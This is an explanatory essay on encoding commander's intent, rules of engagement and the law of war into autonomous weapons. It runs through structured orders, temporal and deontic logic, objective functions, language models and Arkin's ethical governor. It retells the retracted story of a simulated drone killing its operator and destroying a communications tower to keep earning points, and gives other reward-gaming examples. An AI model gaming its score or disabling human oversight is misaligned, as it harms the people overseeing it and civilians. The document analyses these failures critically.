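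In another part of the scenario, the borrowed drone destroys a mine on the wrong side of a politically sensitive boundary. The local maps were too imprecise to show this, and neither the crew nor the drone consulted better satellite data. With RECITAL, the operator would receive an alert and regain control from the drone for that part of the mission. The strait boat has nobody to pass control to. It would receive all its authority in harbour and keep it until noon, when the order expires.

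McDermott and Folds built the prototype and a simple simulation, but reported no trial comparing operators with and without RECITAL. Their model represents the software that would find the relevant context only as a "single black box", and they call the research "highly conceptual". Their work is more useful as a list of what a transfer of authority must include than as evidence that a machine would act on it correctly.

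### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have gone further towards writing orders that software can check. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) concluded that qualified robots can correctly follow human orders if the orders are well structured. The weapons manufacturer Raytheon Missiles & Defense, where Wu was an engineer, funded the project.

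The method first divides a mission into goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, and the planners decide in advance what follows each outcome. If a vehicle deploys successfully, it moves to the next phase. If deployment fails, it tries to fix the problem, and after an exception it holds or waits for further instructions. In the researchers' earlier work, an exception meant that the vehicle was about to break a constraint.

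For the strait boat, an encounter with a suspicious vessel could look like this:

| Goal | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that it is an armed attack boat closing on the convoy | Go to goal 2 | Resume patrol | Hospital ship too close: hold fire and block the vessel's path |
| 2. Turn it back with two warnings | Resume patrol | Go to goal 3 | Hospital ship too close: hold fire and block the vessel's path |
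| 3. Stop it with the gun | Resume patrol | Gun jams: block the vessel's path | Fishing boat in the line of fire: cease fire and block the vessel's path |

Waiting for instructions is no use without a radio link, so each exception leads to something the boat can do by itself.

Planners then write the goals in Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a text format with labelled fields, which tools can translate into commands for different robots. Next, they express the mission as an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. Its basic concepts are missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. People can read the ontology, and software called a reasoner can apply logical rules to it.

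For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal. A vehicle qualifies for the mission only if it can carry out every goal and recognise when it is about to break any constraint. If the strait boat could not recognise the hospital ship, it would not qualify for an order that required it to keep its fire away from that ship.

Such a check is reliable only if the facts people enter are correct and complete. If an engineer records that the camera can recognise the hospital ship, the reasoner treats this as true even if the camera fails in fog. A missing fact can also go unnoticed, because the logic of these ontologies treats anything unstated as unknown rather than false. Planners therefore have to declare that the list of sensors is complete, or run a separate search for gaps.

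Another rule prohibits a goal from leading back to itself, so the mission must end and planners can test every route through it. The encounter in the table has only seven routes, so a commander could review them all in a few minutes. But a patrol loops, because the boat returns to watching the strait after each encounter.

The planners could put the whole patrol inside one goal that times out at noon. The mission would certainly end, but the complete check would cover little more than going out, patrolling and coming home, because every decision to shoot would happen inside the patrol goal. They could instead write out ten encounters in a row, which removes the loop but allows more than 280 million possible sequences. Checking each branch once would still be quick, but it could miss problems that build up, such as running out of ammunition before the ninth attack boat arrives.

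The last step is simulation. Planners watch the mission run, revise the order and repeat the process until they consider it ready.

In the 1990s, the school researchers' first uncrewed submarine, Phoenix, derived its actions by logical inference from rules and facts. It completed its missions at sea, but nobody could prove in advance that the top-level software was correct, and the researchers came to see this as a serious limitation. They replaced the inference with flowcharts, which resemble detailed orders more than mission command.

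### The four naval scenarios

Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four missions of increasing difficulty. In the first, an uncrewed vehicle helps a nearby ship recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. In the second, the vehicle finds and follows a drifting lifeboat far from its commander. In the third, it chases pirates who are trying to seize a merchant ship, warns them and, if the situation escalates far enough, uses lethal force. The researchers documented the sailor mission most fully, including its code, logical queries and simulation.

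In the fourth scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals, hoping to provoke an attack on it. In one version, the defenders' system immediately sends a swarm of robots, which mistakenly attacks friendly or neutral shipping. The researchers call this a war crime. In the other version, the order requires the system to observe and interpret the situation before it decides, and its constraints prevent an automatic counterattack.

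This illustrates how the structure of an order can prevent a disaster, but does not measure how often it would. The two results follow largely from how the researchers wrote the two sets of orders. The better version also depends on people, since at the highest of the researchers' four proposed qualification levels, a person confirms whether a contact is friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and lethal force requires authorisation.

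Nobody could confirm anything for the boat in the strait. Its order could instead forbid firing at any white ship with red crosses, whatever signals the ship seems to emit. That rule would defeat this particular trick, but only if someone had thought of the trick before the boat left harbour.

Brutzman and colleagues conclude that people can maintain control over long distances and long periods, even when an enemy disrupts communications. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a commander can know in advance how the order branches. If a vehicle mistakes a fishing boat for an attack boat, it will follow the order as written but take the wrong branch.

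### "Always" and "until"

Some requirements apply throughout a mission or until a certain event, which makes them awkward to draw as steps in a flowchart. Temporal logic is a branch of logic for statements about time, and it can express such requirements directly. With G for "always" and U for "until", two rules for the strait boat might be:

> G (hospital ship within one nautical mile → do not fire)
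>
> (do not fire at vessel *v*) U (vessel *v* has received two warnings)

The second rule could impose an unintended requirement, because in standard temporal logic "A until B" also requires B to happen eventually. If the rule applied to every vessel in the strait, the boat would have to warn each fishing boat twice, even if none came near the convoy. A variant called "weak until" removes this requirement. A commander who approved the rule in plain English might never notice which version the programmer had used.

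In *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation*, Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström (2013) describe a mission language for uncrewed aircraft that is based on a form of temporal logic. They designed it with disaster relief in mind and ran a prototype on several research aircraft. They consider it essential that an operator can leave parts of a mission open. An operator might ask for a camera scan from a height of 30 to 50 metres, followed by a landing at either of two bases or anywhere in a marked area. The aircraft's planning software chooses the details within those limits.

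An operator may not know exactly how fast each aircraft can fly a route, so the onboard software also helps determine whether the mission is feasible. This approach is closer to mission command than a fixed flowchart is, and the strait commander could use it to leave the boat's patrol route unspecified.

### The strait mission as data

The table below encodes the intent of the strait mission. The first four fields come from the 2008 rule. The last two are additions, one for constraints and one for the transfer of authority.

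| Field | Entry for the boat | What the entry loses |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded purpose | In order that: convoy passes safely | Why the convoy matters, and how much risk it justifies |
| Key tasks | Patrol marked area, 06:00 to noon; stop armed attack boats that try to enter, warning them first | Whether the patrol still makes sense if the convoy turns back |
| End state | At noon: convoy clear of strait; no report of harm to other traffic | Harm that nobody detects |
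| Expressives | Use of force: low; acceptable risk to the boat itself: high | How to weigh these against the convoy's safety |
| Constraints | Always: no fire at fishing boats or the hospital ship; no fire within one nautical mile of the hospital ship | Dangers that nobody listed |
| Authority | Passes to the boat at 06:00; expires at noon | Any way to take it back sooner |

Constraints need their own field because the end state describes the situation at noon, while the ban on harming civilians applies at every moment before then. If the ban appeared only in the end state, the software might treat it as one desired result among several. It might then sink a fishing boat to save the convoy and count the mission as a partial success.

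The form records times, places, permitted targets and prohibitions well. A second officer can check them, and a lawyer can ask for a change to a single entry. The purpose is much harder to record. A captain might risk the boat to save one ship if the convoy carries medicine for a besieged city, but might stay further back if it carries spare parts that could wait a week. The purpose field would contain the same words in both cases.

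The form also records what success looks like but not when to give up. The commander could add an instruction to return if the convoy has not appeared by 10:00. That would prevent a pointless patrol, but it would also leave a convoy that was two hours late unprotected just as it arrived. A captain would look for other signs, such as whether the attack boats were still waiting for something. Each of those signs would need its own entry on the form.

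People often misunderstand intent too. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes a field experiment by Lawrence Shattuck. Battalion commanders wrote orders that included their intent, and company commanders used these to write their own. Shattuck then presented the company commanders with changes to the situation. In some cases they could no longer complete their task but could still serve the larger aim, and in others they had finished early. The battalion commanders judged that only 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, and that six of those 17 were not very good matches. How long the officers had worked together made no significant difference.

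Some of the officers disagreed about what ordinary military terms such as "delay" meant. A structured order could help, because people would have to agree on definitions for its vocabulary before the mission. It would help less in a situation nobody had anticipated, which is what Shattuck was testing.

Holder also describes a 2007 experiment in which people understood intent better, and adapted better, when it stated priorities such as risk and cost than when it prescribed particular courses of action. The strait order could therefore put the safety of civilians first, then the convoy's, then the boat's. The ranking would not include the reason the convoy mattered, but it would give the software some guidance in a case no other entry covered.

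### A consistent order can still be unwise

Brutzman and colleagues check that an order is coherent, precise, unambiguous and free of contradictions. These properties are useful, but a bad order can have them too. Suppose the navy tells its boat to fire at every vessel that enters the area faster than 25 knots, and at no others. The order is precise and contains no contradiction, and the boat's radar can measure speed, but the boat would fire on the speedboat taking an injured fisherman to the hospital ship.

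Simulation could reveal the problem only if someone included a fast civilian boat among the test cases and then objected to the result. A reasoner can detect the problem only if people have also encoded a rule that the order breaks. The commander, legal adviser and others who know the strait still have to read the order and consider what would happen under it if things went wrong.

Some sensible orders would also fail the checks. A good captain can follow the order "hold your fire if something looks wrong", but the boat has no sensor that can make that judgment. The planners would have to replace the phrase with a list of conditions the boat can detect, and the list would leave out some of what the captain would have noticed.

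## Giving intent as a goal, a weighting or plain language

A structured order covers only the situations its planners wrote into its fields. Looser encodings leave more for the software to work out. The commander could give the strait boat a score to maximise, a set of weights for competing priorities, or a plain-language statement for a language model to read.

### A goal to maximise

An objective function is a formula that gives every possible outcome a number. Software compares the available plans and picks the one with the highest expected number. It doesn't need a separate rule for each situation, so it can handle cases that nobody listed. However, anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the choice.

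Suppose the boat can follow one of three plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Attack boats disabled | Chance that the convoy passes unharmed | Fishing boats hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard: stay in the channel and turn attackers back with warnings | 1 | 95% | 0 |
| Chase: leave the channel and hunt the attack boats | 5 | 60% | 0 |
| Clear: fire on every small vessel near the channel | 4 | 98% | 3 |

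The commander wants attack boats stopped. A programmer encodes this as one point for each boat the gun disables, because disabled boats are easy to count. Chase scores highest, with five points, although it leaves the convoy unprotected. Guard scores only one because attackers that turn back add no points.

The programmer could instead score the purpose, giving each option 100 points multiplied by the probability that the convoy passes safely. Guard then scores 95 points, Chase 60 and Clear 98, so the boat would carry out Clear and hit three fishing boats because that option scores three points more than Guard.

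One remedy is to subtract penalty points for a bad result. At five points per fishing boat, Clear falls to 83 and Guard scores higher. But if fog makes it hard to direct warnings at the right vessels, Guard's chance of success might drop to 70%. Clear doesn't depend on telling vessels apart, so it still scores 83 and ranks first again. To put Guard ahead, the penalty would have to exceed 9.3 points per boat, and it would have to be higher still on a worse day. A five-point penalty in effect equates one fishing boat with five percentage points of the convoy's safety.

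A constraint against hitting fishing boats removes every plan that would hit one before the software compares scores. It therefore rules out Clear on both days, however poor the alternatives are. But the constraint does not correct a bad goal. If plans still earned points for disabling attackers, Chase would still rank first.

Constraints are also harder to write when outcomes are uncertain. Every shot has some chance of hitting the wrong vessel, so a ban on any such risk would stop the gun from ever firing. The commander has to set a limit instead, such as a 1% chance per shot. If errors are independent, 20 shots at that limit carry an 18% chance of at least one wrong hit, so the mission needs its own limit too.

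### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a now well-known story about a badly chosen score. It concerned a simulated drone trained to earn points by destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator who had the final say and sometimes refused. In Hamilton's account, reproduced in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. The trainers then subtracted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the refusals.

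No such test took place. On 2 June the society published a correction, in which Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and called the story a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no further details of the thought experiment or its origin. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

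The story is not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but its reasoning about scores is sound. If destroying a site earns points whether or not the operator approved the attack, the operator's refusal only lowers the score. Penalizing one way of preventing refusals leaves other ways available. The War Zone asked why the designers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks. A constraint on targets would block them, and awarding points only for approved attacks would remove the gain from preventing refusals.

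Badly specified goals can also make a weapon do too little. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained a simulated swarm of 25 drones to reach a defended target. The reward subtracted points for every drone that enemy defences could detect, so the swarm lost points just for approaching the target. The drones also had no direct information about where the target was. Every version of the swarm learned to hover at a safe distance until time ran out, and training for longer did not help.

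Jiang then counted risk only within the lethal range of enemy weapons, gave the drones the target's position relative to their own, and rewarded partial progress. He also lowered the share of the swarm that had to arrive together from 50% to 30%. After these changes, the best learned method completed 35% to 62% of its missions, depending on how many communication links the test removed. In the strait, a similar mistake would be to subtract points for every minute the boat spent near an armed vessel, because the boat would then avoid the attackers it was supposed to stop.

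### Intent as a set of weights

The US Air Force has publicly asked companies for software that encodes a commander's intent as a formal utility function, another name for an objective function, and that can direct 200 drones when communications are poor. Jiang took this request as motivation for his invented scenario and split the reward into five parts. The commander's intent becomes five weights that add up to one:

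> reward = *w*₁ × mission progress + *w*₂ × own survival + *w*₃ × enemy losses + *w*₄ × time + *w*₅ × risk

Drone losses, elapsed time and risk count as negative amounts. In principle, a commander in a hurry can raise *w*₄ before launch, and the software will fly faster without retraining.

Jiang tested one trained swarm with four sets of weights, one balanced and the others favouring survival, speed or enemy losses. The swarm completed no missions with any of them, and its behaviour changed little from one set to another. It neutralised 76% of the enemy's units when the weights favoured enemy losses, compared with 78% when they were balanced. A simple hand-written controller that steered towards the target and away from threats completed every mission in the main comparison.

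Jiang attributes the failure to the difficulty of learning one policy that works for every possible weighting. The swarm's rewards were still improving when training stopped, and he used a single consumer graphics card, so longer training on more powerful hardware might succeed. But a commander should not assume that changing a weight changes what the weapon does.

### SYNTHComm

Annett and Giordano's SYNTHComm, short for Synthesized Command and Control, weights behaviour by how quickly it changes. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* presents an autonomous system's activity as a spectrum, A(f), where the frequency f indicates how often a part of the behaviour changes. The slow parts include the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives, and the fast parts are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part to produce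 the behaviour that actually occurs, S(f). If applying the weights means multiplying by them, then:

> S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

A stereo equaliser does this when it turns up the bass and turns down the treble. For the boat in the strait, keeping the channel open until noon is a slow element, and a sudden turn towards a vessel that has changed course is a fast one. With a weight of 1 on the slow elements and 0.3 on the fast ones, the boat would mostly hold its position. The commander might want this, because the enemy could use a decoy to draw the boat away.

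But the speed of a reaction is a poor guide to its importance. If a fishing boat drifts into the line of fire, the armed boat must stop shooting at once, and a weight of 0.3 on that reaction could be fatal. Annett and Giordano allow the weights on fast reactions to rise or fall with the context, but some other part of the system must then recognise which fast reactions matter, and they do not explain how. Multiplying by a weight also can't add a missing aim. If A(f) contains nothing about protecting the hospital ship, that aim stays at zero whatever the weight.

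The article's text defines S(f) as the resulting behaviour, but its figure's caption defines it as "supervisory constraints". In the caption, A(f) stands for autonomy, and influence shifts from S(f) to A(f) as conditions become more dynamic. Read literally, this could mean that the ban on firing at fishing boats weakens just as the strait becomes busy. Annett and Giordano probably don't intend this, since the same caption says that control persists, but a programmer would have to know which definition to implement.

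They also leave open how a commander would set W(f). Someone would have to work out what the numbers measure, who chooses them and how a change from 0.3 to 0.4 affects the chance that the gun fires. Their group is working on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The boat could treat a vessel as "close to the hospital ship" to a degree of 0.7 and gradually become more cautious. This would help it choose a speed or a distance, but a ban on attacking a hospital ship should always apply in full.

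Breaking Defense reports no experiment, so there is no evidence that SYNTHComm works better than a simpler design in which fixed constraints limit all of the boat's reactions, fast and slow. The 2025 version relied more on human approval, partly because, as Annett and Giordano wrote then, such systems could not yet "accurately interpret intent". A description of the model from their institute, INSS, also warns that risk rises when human engagement weakens. In the 2026 version, encoded guidance becomes denser and more precise as direct human interaction decreases. A boat without a radio link would therefore have to rely almost entirely on W(f).

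### Plain language read by a language model

With a language model, the commander could write the order in ordinary words and have the software work out the formula. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military, launched a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for software of this kind, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) says the software should translate a commander's intent from voice, text or touch into "machine execution" by a fleet of vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the autonomous warfare group, wants people to command machines in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". The results were not yet public on 19 November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*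 (2026).

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 language models understand military orders. Each model read packets of ten to twelve documents, each packet about an invented crisis, and wrote the analysis that a planning staff produces before it proposes a plan. Experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten crises. In one crisis, American forces protect Cuban civilians while also preparing plans for regime change in case the president orders it. A good analysis has to recognise the tension between the two missions and keep them separate, because confusing them would support the enemy's claim that the rescue is an invasion.

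The best model met 62% of the requirements. The main group of 16 models passed 66% of items on the higher mission and intent and 72% of items on limits. Models passed 58% of items that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that required them to infer a judgement. About 60% of the failures were omissions. Each analysis also contained three to five of the errors that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an uncertain report as fact.

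Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written analyses for comparison, so these figures don't show that people would do better. Four experienced planners who graded a sample agreed only moderately with one another. The pattern is still a concern for anyone relying on intent, because commanders leave much of what they mean for the reader to infer.

Turning intent into a plan is a separate task. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used language models to plan simulated air attacks on a defended command centre. One component proposes routes, a second estimates the success, losses and time of each, and a third writes the plan with the highest overall utility within limits on ammunition, range and timing. A rule-based checker then returns invalid plans for repair. The plans succeeded in 86% of simulations, compared with 72% when a single model wrote the plan in one step.

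Against a tougher opponent that predicted the attackers' movements, the system's success rate fell to 61%. In the same test, the best general-purpose model reached 49% and the worst 3%. But success meant only destroying the command centre, and the constraints covered only what the aircraft could physically do, so the experiment does not show whether the plans respected a commander's wider purpose or protected anyone on the ground.

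### From words to rules and scores

Other researchers use the language model only to translate the order into formal rules, which conventional software then follows. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates instructions into temporal logic, the notation for requirements such as "always" and "until". Users set a target success rate, and the system prompts them for help when its uncertainty is too high to meet that target. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, it translated 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2% of instructions correctly and prompted users for help in fewer than 0.4% of cases.

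Those rates are high for a single instruction, but the strait order might need ten rules. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is about 8% at a 99.2% success rate and about 44% at 94.4%. The test instructions also came from the same collection as the ones used to calibrate the system, so an unusual order might produce more errors.

*Intent Engine*, a 2026 paper on cloud computing, breaks such errors down by type. It compares methods of turning 716 written requests into limits that a computer network must meet. When a language model received no worked examples, the error rates were 30% for invented limits, 20% for wrong or missing values and 10% for malformed output. A system built for the task cut invented limits and malformed output to below 1% each, but wrong or missing values remained at about 8%. In the strait, an error of that kind could turn a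 distance of one nautical mile from the hospital ship into one kilometre. The rule would look normal, but the gun could fire with the ship 852 metres closer than the commander had allowed.

Checks on the translated order catch some errors. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) turns spoken or written commands into behaviour trees, branching structures that determine which action a robot tries next, and rejects any action that is not on an approved list. The best models scored above 0.60 on a measure of how closely their wording matched a reference answer, but similar wording does not guarantee similar behaviour. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a vehicle can physically carry out an order and identifies any part that it cannot. For example, it would catch an order to be at both ends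 of the strait within two minutes.

A plan can pass such checks and still not do what the user asked. In an example from *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a user wants two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. The language model plans this correctly at first, but when the checking software reports a possible collision, the model may repair the plan by sending one truck after the other. The software accepts the new plan because it is safe and executable, but the researchers count it as a failure because the trucks no longer move in parallel.

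The strait boat's order could go wrong in the same way. If a checker found that the boat had too little time to give two warnings before an attacker reached the convoy, a language model might repair the order by deleting one warning. The commander might have preferred to give the first warning while vessels were further away.

A language model can also write the score. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that people should describe the behaviour they want and let a model produce the reward code, because a sentence about robots working together without collisions expresses more than any single number. This may well save programmers time, but the result is still an objective function with all the problems of Guard, Chase and Clear, and the commander has to find any mistake in code that nobody on the staff wrote.

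### Keeping to written limits

Even if a model understands the order, it has to keep to its limits for six hours. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tested four small language models on ten battlefield commands, along with written policies. Some models did what the user asked but broke a policy. The smallest model succeeded every time, so size alone does not explain the failures. Ten commands are too few for a reliable error rate, and much larger models are now available, but the experiment illustrates why completing a task does not prove that the software respected its limits.

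Small error rates also add up over a long mission. If the boat made one decision a minute and kept to its limits in 99.9% of those decisions, the chance of at least one breach in six hours would be about 30%. This assumes that errors are independent, but one misunderstanding could affect every later decision.

A model that keeps notes as it works is especially exposed to this. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on language models have to reformulate a commander's intent as they work, rather than simply pursue it. The agent's memory can change the context in which it interprets the order. Suppose the boat exchanges fire with an attacker at 07:00 and the model records in its notes that small boats in the area are hostile. By 10:00 it might read "armed attack boats" more broadly than it did in harbour, although the wording of the order is the same.

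Models can also stop partway through a task. In the MA-Bench tests, one model's content filter cut off every analysis of one crisis and four of five analyses of another. A staff officer in harbour could easily switch to a different model, but the same failure at sea could leave the convoy unprotected.

### What a commander can check before use

The looser encodings differ in which part of the work a commander can inspect.

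| Encoding | What the commander can check | What is harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What earns or loses points | Which unexpected plan scores highest |
| Weighting | Which priority has the larger weight | How much a change in weight alters behaviour |
| Plain language | Whether the words express the intent | How the model will interpret them during the mission |

Plain language is the easiest to read, but the staff can learn the least from it about what the boat will do. A formula takes more effort to read, but the staff can work through examples by hand, as with the three plans for the strait. With any encoding, constraints are easier to check when they are written separately than when they are part of a score or a paragraph.

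Reading a finished plan helps in judging how well it will work, but it is not enough. Huang and colleagues compared a language model's and human experts' rankings of seven written plans with the plans' results in simulation. The experts' ranking was closer to the simulated one than the model's was, but their first choice came second in simulation. A plan that the model ranked fourth failed with severe losses.

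A machine could restate its orders for confirmation, as subordinates do. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that language models often correctly translated plain-language goals for video games into a formal planning language. It attributes some of the failures to ambiguity in the original wording and recommends more dialogue and clarification. For the strait boat, a useful question might be whether "armed attack boats" includes a fishing boat with a machine gun on its bow.

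The commander should confirm every constraint, not only those the software flags as uncertain. With the 95% target, the system in *ConformalNL2LTL* never asked for help, yet more than 5% of its translations were wrong.

The machine should restate the encoded order that the boat will execute, preferably through a separate program that has not seen the original text. A language model working from the original text can paraphrase it fluently even when the boat carries a faulty translation. In the truck example, a paraphrase of the user's request would still include "in parallel", but a description of the repaired plan would have one truck waiting for the other.

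Omissions are harder to notice than errors, because a restatement that leaves out the second warning may still sound complete. The staff could compare the restatement with the original line by line, then ask what the boat would do in particular cases, such as when a speedboat carries an injured fisherman to the hospital ship or when the convoy turns back after two hours. The commander would write down what should happen in each case before seeing the answers. Any difference between the two sets of answers would point to a mistake in the encoding or to something the commander had not made clear.

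This confirmation has to happen in harbour, since nobody can answer a question from the boat after 06:00. A language model could draft the constraints, restate them and help the staff think of awkward cases. The boat should then carry the version the commander confirmed, and no language model should be able to rewrite it at sea.

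## Encoding the law of war and rules of engagement

The constraints that the commander confirms in harbour have to include the law of war and the navy's rules of engagement. Both consist largely of statements about what a force must do, may do and must not do. These differ from statements of fact because a force can break a rule without making it false, so "The boat must not fire" can be true even while the boat is firing. Logicians have developed a notation for such statements, and most attempts to put military law into software draw on it.

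### The logic of duties

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces its basic ideas to medieval Islamic and European thought, and its modern form to work that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. The standard system starts with obligation and defines the other two from it. With O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that", F for "it is forbidden that" and ¬ for "not":

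> F *p* = O ¬*p*
>
> P *p* = ¬O ¬*p*

An act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. The second definition can be dangerous in a weapon because, if the programmer assumes the list of prohibitions is complete, the boat is permitted to do anything nobody thought to forbid.

The standard system also assumes that obligations never conflict, which makes it a poor fit for real law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains what goes wrong when breaking one duty creates another. Its example is about a broken promise, but the strait has an equivalent:

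1. The boat must not hit a fishing boat.
2. It must be the case that if the boat hits no fishing boat, it stays on patrol.
3. If the boat hits a fishing boat, it must leave its patrol to help the survivors.
4. The boat hits a fishing boat.

A sensible commander could issue the first three statements as orders, and the fourth could then come true. But in the standard system, statements 1 and 2 imply that the boat must stay on patrol, while 3 and 4 imply that it must leave. This is a contradiction in that system, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that the boat may fire at the survivors.

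### Exceptions and priorities

Lawyers deal with conflicts by writing exceptions and by ranking some rules above others. Defeasible deontic logic does the same. A defeasible rule is one that holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe its form: a list of conditions, an arrow and a conclusion that can be an obligation [O], a permission [P] or a prohibition [F]. A separate ranking settles conflicts. Three rules for the strait might be:

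> r1: vessel(X) ⇒ [F] fire(X)
>
> r2: attackBoat(X), inArea(X), warnedTwice(X) ⇒ [P] fire(X)
>
> r3: surrendering(X) ⇒ [F] fire(X)
>
> Ranking: r2 beats r1, and r3 beats r2

To reach a conclusion, the software needs a supporting rule whose conditions are met. It must also show that every rule supporting the opposite conclusion either has unmet conditions or is overridden by a stronger rule. Suppose an attack boat enters the area and ignores two warnings. Rule r1 forbids firing, but r2 permits it and ranks higher, so the navy's boat may fire. Then the attack boat's crew raises a white flag. Rule r3 now applies and overrides r2, so the navy's boat may no longer fire. Legal reasoning needs this kind of logic because in ordinary logic a new fact can never overturn a conclusion that has already been proved.

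If the programmer forgot to rank r3 above r2, the software could prove neither the permission nor the prohibition once the flag went up. The boat would then shoot the surrendering crew if the programmer had set the gun to fire unless the software proved a prohibition, but it would hold its fire if the gun required a proven permission.

The same choice matters when a rule is missing. Horner and colleagues used language models to translate part of an Australian telecommunications code on customer complaints. One incomplete translation listed four circumstances in which a company may close a complaint, but left out the general rule that it must otherwise keep the complaint open. Leaving out r1 in the strait example would be a similar error. The boat that needs permission would be no less safe, but the other would treat every vessel as a target unless a special prohibition applied.

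Encoding rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues report anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder encodes four to five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. At that rate, a 20-page set of rules of engagement would take at least four working days, and a government may change its rules every week.

### The ethical governor

The founding design for encoding the law of war and rules of engagement in a weapon is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described in 2009. The US Army Research Office funded the work. Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers.

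The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Whenever the software chooses a lethal action, the governor checks it against a stored set of prohibitions and obligations. Those from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires "two-key permission". Those from the rules of engagement are loaded for each mission.

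The main condition can be written as follows, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

> permit an attack only if D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

D means that the robot has identified the target with a level of certainty that planners set before the mission. Each F is a condition that triggers a prohibition, such as a target near a hospital. Each O is a condition that triggers an obligation, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. One prohibition is therefore enough to stop an attack, however many obligations apply, and the robot cannot attack without an obligation. A person must also have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.

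The prototype expressed its constraints with ordinary "and", "or" and "not", without needing deontic logic, and labeled each one as a prohibition or an obligation. Because prohibitions always override obligations, the design avoids conflicting duties, but it has no ranking that would allow an exception to a prohibition.

Requiring an obligation before a robot can attack is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on enemy forces but seldom requires them. This protects against a robot that attacks simply because nothing forbids it. However, it also makes attacking a duty, so the robot cannot choose to spare an enemy, as a soldier can even when the rules allow him to kill.

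If an attack passes these tests, the program considers the expected civilian harm in a separate step. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points. It discards any that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. A table then sets the limit on acceptable collateral damage, which rises from none for the least important targets through low and medium to high for the most important. If the harm is too great, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack. The researchers called the values in the table purely hypothetical.

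They demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone armed with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound guided bombs. They had the drone's other software propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it was authorised to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a rule prohibited engaging targets near cultural landmarks. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and an order required the drone to attack enemy convoys. The governor rejected a release point that would have damaged the hospital, and chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

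Both results followed correctly from the rules, but a programmer decides a lot when encoding the law. The law prohibits attacks on cultural property, and the encoded rule extended this to anything near it. Someone also had to decide that a cemetery counted as cultural property. The encoded rule made the drone more cautious than the law requires. A government may well want that, but a commander ought to know about it.

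A more serious problem is that the program stopped at the first acceptable weapon. Once it found an acceptable release point for the bomb, it did not check whether a Hellfire would spare the taxi. The researchers gave the bomb a 90% chance of success against a small convoy and the missile only 20%, so the bomb may have been the only realistic choice. But attackers must take feasible precautions when choosing weapons, and this procedure compared release points more thoroughly than weapons. The acceptable harm also depended on the convoy's military importance, which the researchers described as relatively low in one place and moderate in another.

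The demonstrations showed that a program could apply a small set of constraints to facts it was given. They did not test whether a drone could establish those facts, and the researchers called accurate identification of targets a major assumption. The wider design also gave the operator an override, which Communications of the ACM compared to a big red button, but the strait boat's operator would have no way to use one.

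### CODORD and rules that people can review

Arkin's group wrote its constraints by hand, whereas CODORD, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to have software draft such constraints from ordinary language. The possible applications listed in DARPA's *Disruption Opportunity* include using rules of engagement accurately and preserving commander's intent down the chain of command.

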